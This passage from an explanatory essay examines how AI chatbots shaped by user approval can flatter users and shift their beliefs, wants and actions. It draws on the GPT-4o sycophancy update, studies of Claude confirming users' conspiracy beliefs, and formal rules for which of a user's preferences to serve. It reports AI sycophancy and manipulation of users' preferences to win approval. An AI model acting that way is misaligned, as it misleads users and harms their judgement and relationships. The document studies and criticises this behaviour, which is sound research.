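### Users who choose the chatbot that agrees with them

A company can also win approval without changing anyone, by attracting people who already like what its system does. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues, 2026) examines what might happen if those people's ratings then shape the system. It draws on an earlier experiment in which Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose the chatbot Grok, and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude, even when the researchers paid them for accurate answers.

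Researchers trained two copies of each of three language models on artificial ratings based on opinion surveys. One copy learned from an audience that was 90% Democratic, and the other from one that was 90% Republican. Both copies then answered 160 political questions that neither had seen. Their answers differed 41% of the time for one model, 21% for another and 12% for the third. Some of these differences may be due to chance, because the researchers did not compare pairs of copies trained on the same audience. But in all five runs with each model, the copies differed on average in the expected political direction. When the researchers gave both copies of a smaller model ratings from the whole population instead, the share of different answers fell from 32% to 4%.

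Users changed the models here, the reverse of what happened with Bob's system, but the two effects could reinforce each other. A man who picks a chatbot because it shares his politics, and then trains it to agree with him more, will hear fewer objections to his views. Törnberg and colleagues explored this loop only in a computer simulation. Their work also suggests caution about rising approval ratings, since a chatbot's ratings may improve over a year because users changed their minds or because the people who disliked it left.

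### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. Users soon complained that it praised whatever they told it, and on 28 April the company began to withdraw it. In a post of 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, OpenAI explained that it had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and noted that such ratings can favour agreeable answers. It believed that this reward and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

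OpenAI's tests before the release had looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the update. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because of the other results.

This is the clearest public case of users' approval pushing a widely used chatbot in a direction that its makers regretted. But the explanation is the company's own early diagnosis of a release that changed several things at once, so nobody outside the company can say how much of the flattery came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The case also differs from Bob's because people already approved of agreeable answers before the update, and the training gave them more. The update was available for only a few days, so it would have had little time to change what its users wanted.

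Other training can counteract this pressure. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic and the University of Toronto, tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. The team wrote 360 prompts that invited a chatbot to take over the user's judgement, for example by asking it to confirm a dubious belief or decide what the user should do. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 answers to each prompt, then used the reward model to score them and selected the answers it scored highest. This selection barely changed the share of answers that took over the user's judgement. The reward model therefore did not strongly encourage the behaviour, but a developer could not rely on it to discourage the behaviour either.

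### Changed beliefs

Suppose a man tells a chatbot that his sister sold their mother's house without asking him, and the chatbot takes his side. He may come to believe that she cheated him, send her an angry message, or stop wanting to be on good terms with her. Any of these changes might last a few days or the rest of his life. People often don't distinguish between these effects when they say that a chatbot has "manipulated" someone, but the evidence for them differs considerably.

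The evidence is strongest for beliefs. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) first measured how often chatbots take the user's side. They used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong, and chose only posts where other members had voted that the poster was. On average, eleven chatbots said the poster was not at fault in 51% of these posts.

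They then ran two experiments. In one, 804 people imagined themselves in such a quarrel and read an AI's answer, which either took their side or agreed with the forum. In the other, 800 people recalled a quarrel from their own lives and discussed it for eight rounds with a chatbot that was set up either to endorse what they had done or not to. Afterwards, people rated how right they had been on a scale from 1 to 7. Those who got the sycophantic AI rated themselves about 2 points higher in the imagined quarrels and 1 point higher in the real ones.

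A one-point difference on a seven-point scale is a large effect for one short conversation. But both groups talked to an AI, so part of the difference may be due to the more critical AI making people doubt themselves. The researchers also heard only one side of the real quarrels, so nobody knows who was right, and some of the people who felt more sure of themselves may have had good reason to.

For *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma and colleagues used AI models to classify 1.5 million real conversations with Claude from one week of December 2025. In 0.076% of them, about one in 1,300, they found a severe risk that Claude would distort the user's picture of reality. In some of these, Claude repeatedly told users that they had correctly detected a conspiracy against them, using words such as "CONFIRMED". In 0.048% of all conversations, users showed signs of having actually adopted a false belief.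 Some had gone on to end relationships or prepare public announcements, and most still held the belief when the conversation ended.

These rates are low, but at a hundred million conversations a day, 0.076% would come to 76,000. They are also uncertain. When the researchers compared the AI's ratings with human ones, over 95% were within one level, but the scale had only four levels. Severe cases are so rare that even small errors could greatly distort the rate. If the AI wrongly flagged just one ordinary conversation in 2,000 as severe, false alarms would account for about two thirds of the 0.076%. The researchers warn against treating their figures as precise.

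An AI can also talk people out of false beliefs. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their reasons for believing it. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo then argued against those reasons for three rounds. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, compared with a group who talked to the AI about something else. A professional fact-checker examined a sample of the AI's claims and rated over 99% of them true.

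GPT-4 Turbo had also been trained on human feedback, so such training does not make a model incapable of contradicting people. The difference was in its instructions, which told the model to change a belief instead of leaving the model to please the user. Like the lesson on back pain, the model also gave people reasons to change their minds.

### Changed behaviour

Cheng and colleagues asked people how willing they were to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship after a quarrel. On the seven-point scale, people with the sycophantic AI were about 1.5 points less willing in the imagined quarrels and 0.5 points less willing in the real ones. The researchers measured only stated willingness and did not find out who later apologised. One possible reason for the lower willingness is that the sycophantic AI mentioned the other person and their point of view less often.

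In 0.018% of conversations, Sharma and colleagues found signs that people had acted against their own values on Claude's advice. Typically they had let Claude write a message to a partner or relative, sent it, and come back to say they regretted it, with remarks such as "it wasn't me". The true figure could well be higher, since people who regret sending a message may not return to tell Claude.

Donations are firmer evidence than questionnaire answers, because people do not usually give away money just to be polite. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a June 2026 preprint by Hackenburg and colleagues, reports that AI systems were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. It also reports that they were more persuasive than champion debaters. But the donations do not show whether people had come to care about the cause or simply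 found it hard to say no. The results also show what AI systems can do when persuasion is the goal, not that training on approval leads them to do it.

### Whether users approve

People mostly do not seem to dislike being flattered or misled, so their ratings are unlikely to correct the problem. In both experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people rated the sycophantic answers about 9% higher in quality, trusted the AI more and were more willing to use it again. Because the researchers assigned people to the two kinds of AI at random, the sycophancy itself must have caused the better ratings.

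Evidence from real use supports the same conclusion. Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of distorting the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions received a higher share of thumbs up than the average conversation. Users rated whole conversations, and nobody knows how they would have rated a franker answer.

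The ratings were also high when users seemed to have actually adopted a false belief. But they were well below average when users seemed to have acted or judged against their own values, probably because the researchers often recognised these cases by the user's regret. Developers can therefore learn from a thumbs down about harm that the user has noticed. But a man who has come to believe falsely, with a chatbot's help, that his neighbours are spying on him will be grateful to the chatbot and rate it highly.

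Many ChatGPT users on a Reddit forum noticed the chatbot's flattery and hated it, according to *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026), a study of 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from the second half of 2025. Some tested the chatbot by proposing a bad business idea, rephrasing a question, or comparing its answers with a rival's. One user complained that it praised even routine technical questions and wrote that he screamed inside after every response.

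Other people on the forum wanted the chatbot to agree with them. Some were isolated, or were dealing with trauma or mental illness, and said its support helped. A woman who knows the chatbot is flattering her, and uses it for comfort after a bad day, may well keep that preference on reflection. Noshin and colleagues conclude that developers should not try to remove sycophancy altogether. But their sample cannot show how common either attitude is, because they searched for posts with words related to sycophancy and so missed people who had not noticed the flattery.

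### Changed wants

There is less evidence that chatbots change what people want. The best comes from Cheng and colleagues, whose participants became less willing to make peace and more willing to return to the AI. Random assignment shows that the AI caused these changes in what they wanted to do.

But a want can change because a belief has changed. Someone who comes to think he did nothing wrong has no reason to apologise, though he may value honesty and his friends as much as before. Correcting the belief could show whether his values have changed. The man in the earlier example might find a letter in which his sister did ask him about the house. If he immediately wants to ring her, the chatbot had changed only his belief about what she did. If he still does not care whether he sees her again, something else has changed too.

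If a user's only problem is a false belief, learning the facts can correct what he wants, just as Helen would stop wanting her bag if she learned it was counterfeit. But if the chatbot has changed what he cares about, learning the facts will not change him back, and a developer would have to decide which of his attitudes to respect.

The model of Bob's case does not distinguish his preferences from his beliefs and moods. Carroll and colleagues let θ stand for anything in a person that affects his scores, because the usual methods for learning what people want cannot separate preferences from the rest. They think it would generally be strange to call a change of belief a change in what someone values. But Bob's scores would be the same whether he had acquired a new taste or still loved truth as much as before and had a false idea of where to find it.

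Sharma and colleagues looked more directly for changes in values. They often found people asking Claude for moral verdicts, such as whether a partner was abusive or whether they themselves were in the wrong. Such requests put people at risk of adopting the chatbot's values in place of their own. In a sample of 1.5 million conversations, they found no clear case of this. But this is weak evidence that it never happens, because they could recognise a case only if the user said something revealing in the same conversation, and someone whose values had changed would probably not describe the result as a mistake.

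### Changes that last

The best evidence of a lasting effect concerns conspiracy beliefs, which people were better off without. Costello and colleagues questioned their participants again after two months and found that the drop in these beliefs had not faded. A short conversation with an AI can therefore have effects that last long after it ends, at least when the AI gives people evidence they can remember.

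The studies of flattery and dependence did not follow people over time. Cheng and colleagues measured attitudes after a single session, and participants may have felt less sure of themselves by the next morning or after telling a friend the story. Sharma and colleagues analyzed conversations separately and could not follow users from one to the next. They found that conversations that users rated became riskier between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June 2025. But different people may have been using Claude or rating it by then, or users may have become more willing to discuss their troubles with it.

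Bob's case shows that a system can benefit from changing a user even if the change is temporary. Bob returns to normal as soon as the system stops influencing him, so the system benefits by never stopping. A chatbot that many people use every day could affect them in the same way, even if two weeks without it would end the effect. An experiment that tested people months after they had stopped using the chatbot would miss this effect.

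To test the whole process, researchers would have to randomly assign people to an assistant that keeps learning from their ratings or to one that does not. They would need to ask both groups for several months what they wanted and why, then take the assistants away and ask again. None of these studies did this with real people. Williams and colleagues considered training their chatbots on real users, but thought it would be very expensive and, for conversations about drugs and violence, possibly unethical.

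## Which preferences an AI system should serve when it can change them

Bob disliked conspiracy theories until his recommender system showed him some, and then he wanted more. A developer who has promised to satisfy Bob's preferences therefore has to decide which ones to satisfy, the old or the new. Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers. They assume that the system already knows every state of mind Bob could be in, how he would score each action in each state, and what would move him from one state to another. No real system knows this much about anyone, so if the answers still go wrong, collecting more data will not fix them.

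### Eight rules for Bob

One way to remove the incentive to change Bob is to keep using the scores he gave before the system started. The system then looks for the policy that maximises

E[ Σ R_θ0(s_t, a_t, s_t+1) ], summed over the steps t = 0 to H − 1

Here H is the number of steps and E is the average over chance events. R_θ0(s_t, a_t, s_t+1) is the score that Bob, in his original state of mind θ0, gives to action a_t when it takes the world from state s_t to state s_t+1. The rule based on Bob's scores at each moment has the same form, except that θ can change from one step to the next.

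This initial-reward rule protects Bob if he starts out disliking conspiracy theories. The system earns 10 a step for leaving him alone and loses 100 a step for showing him the theories, however much he might come to enjoy them. But if he already believed them when the developers collected his scores, the system earns 100 a step by showing him more. If his sister then talks him out of his beliefs, the system will try to bring him back, because it still uses the old scores. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in. Collecting new scores every month might not help, because once Bob has gone back to his beliefs, he will again say that he wants more conspiracy theories.

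A therapy chatbot could do the same to Charlie. He approves of his unhealthy patterns of thought when the chatbot learns his preferences, so it would keep encouraging those patterns even if he would otherwise have come to question them.

The rule can also push a person away from his original preferences. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek longs to be a poet but would hate it once he became one. An assistant that followed his original ambition would get him to write poetry and keep him writing, even though he would by then rate every step at −10.

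The table shows what each rule implies for Bob, using the scores from the earlier example.

| Whose scores count | If Bob starts out disliking conspiracy theories | If Bob already believes them | How the rule can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob as he was (initial reward) | Leave him alone | Keep showing them | Locks in old wants |
| Bob at each moment, over all steps (real-time reward) | Show them, if there are at least three steps | Keep showing them | Rewards influence |
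| Bob at each moment, looking one step ahead (myopic reward) | Leave him alone | Keep showing them | Still rewards quick influence, such as clickbait |
| Bob as he ends up (final reward) | Show them | Keep showing them | Rewards influence even more strongly |
| Bob as he would have been without the system (natural shifts reward) | Leave him alone | Show one more, then stop | Cannot help him change for the better |
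| Bob at each moment, with a ban on changing him (constrained real-time reward) | Leave him alone | Leave him alone | Often does nothing |
| One version of Bob that the developer chooses (privileged reward) | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice | The developer has to justify the choice |
| Every version of Bob (ParetoUD) | Leave him alone | Leave him alone | Often does nothing |

The final-reward rule is the worst for Bob, because it ignores his original objections. In a single step, the system can show him a theory and convert him, and he then scores that step at +100 instead of the +10 he would have given for being left alone. The rule has a reasonable basis, since people are often better judges of an experience in hindsight. It also resembles ordinary RLHF, in which annotators judge answers after reading them, when any flattery has already had its effect.

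Two of the rules depend on the state of mind Bob would have had without the system. The natural-shifts rule scores each step by the state of mind he would have had at that point. If he already believes the theories but would have dropped them after one step without the system, the system shows him one more theory, because he would still have believed them at that step, and then stops. This rule does not help Derek, who would have kept his ambition without interference, so the assistant would still push him into poetry. The constrained rule goes further and forbids any policy that changes how a person's state of mind would have developed, which would also prevent a mathematics tutor from making a pupil enjoy algebra.

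Under the privileged-reward rule, the developer picks one version of Bob and uses only that version's scores. Coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's proposal to follow what people would want if they knew more and thought faster, is a rule of this type. Carroll and colleagues don't object to the rule if the developer chooses well, but choosing which version of Bob to use is the problem she needed help with.

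ParetoUD, which Carroll and colleagues propose themselves, accepts a policy π only if it passes this test:

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(doing nothing), for every state of mind θ the person could reach

EU_θ is the average total score the person would give in state of mind θ. Among the policies that pass, the system must choose one that it cannot improve for one version of the person without making things worse for another. If both versions of Bob would welcome a reminder to pay the electricity bill, the system may send it. It may not show conspiracy theories, because the version of Bob who dislikes them would rather it did nothing.

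This is the safest of the eight rules, but it gives a veto to every version of Bob that the system could bring about. Suppose Bob dislikes conspiracy theories and would enjoy some careful journalism. If he would hate that journalism after coming to believe the theories, the system may not show it to him, even if only the system's own influence could make him a believer. Carroll and colleagues accept that the rule will often permit nothing, and they suggest that developers should then ask whether to build the system in the first place.

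### Corruption and education with the same scores

Diana, the tired woman on the sofa whose AI trainer can nudge her to exercise, gives the same scores as Bob. A rule based only on the scores and on which actions lead to which states of mind must therefore treat the two cases alike. It must either allow both the trainer to nudge Diana and the system to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, or forbid both.

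Most of us would judge the exercise case and the conspiracy theory case differently because we know things about exercise and conspiracy theories that the mathematics leaves out. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the formal structure of a case may not be enough to identify the right rule. Hayek objected to Galbraith on similar grounds, arguing that a want can be important even if production created it.

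Armstrong and Mindermann found that a person's behaviour alone is not enough to determine what he values. The difficulty here goes further, because the system has every score that Bob and Diana would ever give and still cannot determine which of them it would be helping.

Carroll and colleagues say that their model can express people's preferences about being changed only indirectly, and that it might be useful to let people score the change itself. Diana might say that she would be grateful to anyone who got her moving, while Bob might say that he never wants a machine to alter his politics, and these answers would separate the two cases. But a system that can change what Bob thinks of conspiracy theories may also be able to change what he thinks of being converted, and the developer would then have to decide which of his views on conversion to use.

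Carroll and colleagues point out that people help one another in acceptable ways without a theory of which self to serve, and they hope that AI assistants can too.

### Three reasons for wanting a burger

One Thursday evening Alice, who had asked her AI assistant to refuse her fast food, tells it to forget all that and order a burger. She might have any of three reasons:

- She has recovered. Her doctor says that she can eat what she likes.
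- She is tired and hungry, and will be annoyed with herself in the morning.
- The assistant has spent weeks soothing her worries about her health.

If she has recovered, the assistant should order the burger. If she is tired, the instruction to refuse was meant for evenings like this one, though some people would say an adult may change her mind. If the assistant has soothed her, her request is poor evidence of what is good for her, because the training rewarded the assistant for making her easy to please.

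An assistant would refuse in all three cases if it served her original preferences, and order in all three if it served her present ones. A better rule would distinguish between the cases.

### A limit on moving people from a baseline

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that AI systems cannot avoid influencing what people want and should do so within limits. They think that ParetoUD would too often tell a system to do nothing. One of their proposals compares a person's preferences under the system's policy, π, with what they would have been under a baseline policy, π0. The divergence at time t is

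Δ(t) = d(E_π[θ_t], E_π0[θ_t])

where θ_t stands for the person's preferences at that time, E is again an average, and d is some measure of distance. The total divergence over the whole period must not exceed a budget B, and the divergence at any one time must not exceed a maximum, δ_max.

Suppose Alice's wish for fast food, rated from 0 to 10, would stay at 3 for four weeks without the assistant. With the soothing assistant, it is 3, 4, 5 and 6 in successive weeks. The divergences are 0, 1, 2 and 3, which total 6, so a budget of 5 would rule this policy out. If Alice has recovered, her wish may also have grown, but it would have grown without the assistant, because her doctor would have told her the same thing. The divergence is then zero, which is within the budget. The rule therefore separates changes the assistant caused from those it did not. If Alice is merely tired, she would have been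 tired without the assistant too, so the rule gives no guidance on whether to order the burger.

The result depends heavily on the baseline. Suppose Alice lives among burger advertisements, and without help her wish would rise to 3, 5, 7 and 9. An assistant that holds her wish at 3, as she asked, produces divergences of 0, 2, 4 and 6. Their total of 12 is more than twice the budget, so the rule would forbid the help she wanted. The developer could choose a different baseline, such as what would happen if Alice saw a good dietitian. Kanwal and Tran suggest something similar for education, where the comparison might be with a human tutor. But the developer can't choose the dietitian over the advertisements without first deciding which influence is better for Alice.

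Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that a baseline of no intervention is not good enough where a person's existing path involves addiction, violence or discrimination, and that a system might have to intervene to preserve the person's agency. The same would be true of Jayamma, who had accepted lower pay than men at the brick kiln. An assistant might be right to tell her that she was entitled to equal pay, even if this moved her a long way from her baseline.

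The formula has two weaknesses that do not depend on the baseline. Kanwal and Tran intend the maximum δ_max to limit how fast preferences change, but it limits the size of the gap. If δ_max is 2, the assistant may open a gap of 2 in one evening. The averages can also hide large changes. A policy that is equally likely to raise or lower Alice's wish by 4 has an average effect of zero, so it would pass any limit even though it is certain to change her wish by 4.

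They propose further limits, which they leave open to revision. A system should not set a person's short-term wants against their deeper commitments, and when it is unsure what they want, it should keep their options open. The person should also not reject the result when they look back on it. This last one has the same fault as the final-reward rule, because a soothed Alice looks back from her new state of mind and has no complaint.

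The remaining limit, which Kanwal and Tran call epistemic integrity, may be more useful. Under it, a system must not, on average, increase the factual error in the beliefs behind a person's preferences. Unlike Carroll and colleagues, Kanwal and Tran represent beliefs separately from preferences. If the assistant soothed Alice by telling her that burgers are harmless to someone with her condition, we can tell that it broke the limit without deciding how much health ought to matter to her. But an assistant could teach her to worry less without telling her anything false, and so stay within the limit.

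Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that this is a sketch. They do not specify how to measure distance, how large the budget should be or which baseline to use, and a real system could only guess at Alice's preferences from what she says and does.

### Desires that users endorse

Brown recommends that a system instead serve a user's second-order desires, such as a wish to be less fond of burgers. Current recommender systems do this badly because they learn mostly from behaviour. A user who stops scrolling at a video for twelve seconds may have enjoyed it, hated it, or been distracted. Even if he enjoyed it, he may think such videos are a waste of his time.

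Brown would therefore have platforms ask users what they want to see, through short surveys, a choice of feeds run by other organisations, or conversation with the system. Many users ignore the controls they already have, but these are mostly buttons for seeing fewer posts of some kind, and people may put more effort into using controls that make a real difference. Brown cites an experiment by the economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song, who let people set limits on their phone use that were hard to override. 78% of participants set binding limits and kept using them to the end of the experiment without being paid to. Screen time fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%.

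This approach handles the case of the tired Alice well. She wants a burger, but she also wants not to give in to such wants, and the assistant knows this because she told it. If she has recovered, she no longer wants to resist, and the assistant can learn this by asking. The two cases may be hard to tell apart that evening, since a tired woman can easily persuade herself that she has recovered. The assistant could order the burger and ask her about it in the morning, and her answer would at least help it next time.

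The approach fails once Alice has been soothed, because she now wants burgers and is content to want them, just as Beth was content with the love of work that the brainwashers had given her. Kanwal and Tran's limit covers this case but not the tired evening, so a developer would have some reason to use both the approach and the limit.

Brown also sees a danger in giving users too much control. The BBC journalist Ellie House realised that she was bisexual after Netflix and Spotify kept recommending programmes and music with lesbian or bisexual themes. She probably would not have asked for those themes if she had needed to approve every category in advance. An assistant that offered Alice only the food she had already endorsed might similarly keep her from discovering that she cares more about Friday pizza with her colleagues than about her diet.

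Brown proposes that the system explain its recommendations. He imagines Farah, a progressive Muslim whose feed fills with posts for conservative Muslim women. She concludes that she must behave like a conservative and starts avoiding her relatives, but she may be seeing the posts because she lives in Whitechapel, a part of London with many Muslims. If the platform had told her this, she would not have drawn a false conclusion about herself. But the most sophisticated recommender systems are the hardest to explain.

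### What it costs users to steer a system

When a platform does not ask users what they want, they can try to train it by ignoring what they do not want. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, calculates when this is worth the effort. In the model, a deliberate part of the user decides whether to look at a suggestion, and an impulsive part decides how long to keep looking. The system's only objective is to keep people looking.

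Suppose Alice uses a food app of this kind. She looks at a page of burgers for twice as long as at a page of salads, but she gets 10 units of benefit from each page of salads and only 8 from each page of burgers. Most of the app's other users really prefer burgers, so it shows burgers first. If she looks at whatever appears, nothing prompts the app to show her anything else.

In the model, she can reveal what she wants by refusing a page of burgers, because people who prefer burgers never refuse one. But the refusal costs her the 8 units she would have got from that page. Let γ be the weight she gives to each page compared with the one before it. If she always accepts burgers, her total is 8/(1 − γ). If she refuses once and gets salads from then on, it is 10γ/(1 − γ). Refusing is better only if γ is greater than 0.8. Shirali expresses this as a horizon, roughly the number of pages she has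 to take into account:

1/(1 − γ) > benefit of salads / (benefit of salads − benefit of burgers) = 10/(10 − 8) = 5

The required horizon would be 20 pages if the burgers were worth 9.5 to her, but only 1.25 pages if they were worth 2. A user who does not look far enough ahead keeps accepting burgers, and her behaviour serves the app's goal instead of her own.

Adding a button that does nothing but takes a little effort to press can help her. Suppose the effort lowers her payoff by 1 unit. People who are happy with burgers have no reason to press the button, so when she does, the app learns what she wants. She can still look at some of the burgers in the meantime. With these numbers, the required horizon falls from 5 pages to 3.5.

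These are theorems about idealised users. Shirali assumes that users know what benefits them and that their interests do not change during a session, so the model applies to temptation but not to a system that changes what people want. The button helps the tired Alice but not the soothed Alice, who would never press it.

### Norms for a good assistant

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think it is a mistake to look for the right preferences to serve. If someone changes her mind because she has learned something, an assistant can aim at her better-informed preferences. But people's values also change through drift, through a deliberate decision, or in response to an oppressive or addictive environment, and the later values may be no better informed than the earlier ones. Combining the preferences of all of a person's past, present and future selves would require weights, and nobody knows how to set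 them.

One proposal is that an AI system should follow the norms that suit its role, as an accountant or a nurse does. A general assistant should therefore do what a good assistant would do. It would admit that it is unsure what a person wants, and help with hard choices without pretending to know the best answer. It would respect the person's values, which can take priority over a passing request. It would let those values change through reflection, experiment or even drift, but would not manipulate them. It may also refuse to harm other people.

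Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that developers already, in effect, train AI systems to follow norms, without saying so. An annotator who compares two answers for a chatbot company is usually applying a norm the company has given her, by judging which answer is more helpful, truthful or harmless rather than which she would enjoy more.

The main advantage of this approach is that it judges what the assistant did, whatever Alice ends up wanting. Spending weeks soothing her to get high ratings would be bad behavior, even if she ended up perfectly happy. Nobody has to decide whether the earlier or the later Alice is the real one. Similarly, California's highest court let former members of the Unification Church sue over the recruiters' deception without ruling on anyone's faith.

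The norms do not determine what the assistant should do when Alice is tired. If her values take priority over passing requests, it should refuse to order the burger. If respecting her autonomy takes priority, it should probably order the burger. A sensible human assistant might say "you asked me to stop you", but order the burger if she insists. Another might think that a promise to refuse is worthless unless it holds on evenings like this.

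Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would have the people affected settle such questions by negotiating and agreeing on standards. This is fairer than leaving the questions to a company, and it is easier to imagine people agreeing on how an assistant should behave than on how to live. But somebody has to decide who is affected. Alice and her family clearly are, and the burger chain is too, in a sense. The negotiators' views will also have causes. If most of them have used flattering assistants for years, they may agree on a norm that permits flattery. Baum described this circularity for any standard based on people's opinions.

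### The rules that developers publish

Some AI companies have already written norms of this kind. Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in January 2026 and uses it in training. The constitution says Claude should not influence people by exploiting psychological weaknesses or bypassing their reason, and should appeal to their emotions only when the appeal is accurate and relevant. If Claude would not be comfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, the constitution treats that as a warning sign. The ban on bypassing reason resembles Sunstein's test of whether an influence leaves enough room for reflection, and the warning sign resembles Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's view that manipulation is hidden influence.

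The constitution's standard for reliance is close to the endorsement test, since users may depend on Claude in ways they would endorse on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, but if they have said they want to improve their skills, Claude should take that into account. The constitution also asks Claude to care about users' long-term well-being, but warns against paternalism and says that people may make their own decisions about their lives.

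OpenAI's equivalent is its Model Spec. The December 2025 version forbids an assistant to steer users in pursuit of its own agenda, whether by psychological manipulation, by concealing relevant facts or by selective emphasis. This rule is nearest to Klenk's account because it depends on the purpose of the influence. The Model Spec also forbids sycophancy, and assistants are meant to support a user's ties to other people instead of encouraging isolation or emotional dependence. Whether reliance is acceptable under that rule depends partly on its effects on a person's life, much as Nussbaum judges a preference by its content. A chatbot that encouraged a user to give up her friends for it would break the rule even if she was glad to have done so and might therefore pass the endorsement test.

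Both texts describe how an assistant should behave, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend, but each company decides what its own text says. Neither gives a definite answer about Alice's burger. Under the Model Spec, a user's later instruction normally replaces an earlier one, which seems to favour ordering the burger whatever her reason. But the assistant should also consider what she meant by the earlier request. Claude would have to weigh her long-term well-being against her right to decide what to eat.

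A published rule is not evidence that models follow it. OpenAI's Model Spec already included a rule against sycophancy in February 2025, two months before the GPT-4o update that flattered users. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that an updated version of GPT-5 responded as intended in 97% of difficult test conversations about emotional reliance, compared with 50% for the previous version. This suggests that the model improved, but OpenAI chose the conversations and automated graders scored the responses, so the figures do not show how often the model complies in ordinary use.

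Sharma and colleagues studied ordinary use of Claude, but they did so before Anthropic published the constitution, and they were looking for harm to users' judgement, not for breaches of particular rules.

The rule on reliance would be the hardest to check, because researchers could not tell from a conversation whether the user would endorse depending on Claude. They would have to ask users directly, and probably also ask some who had gone without Claude for a few weeks, in case the habit of using it was affecting the answers.
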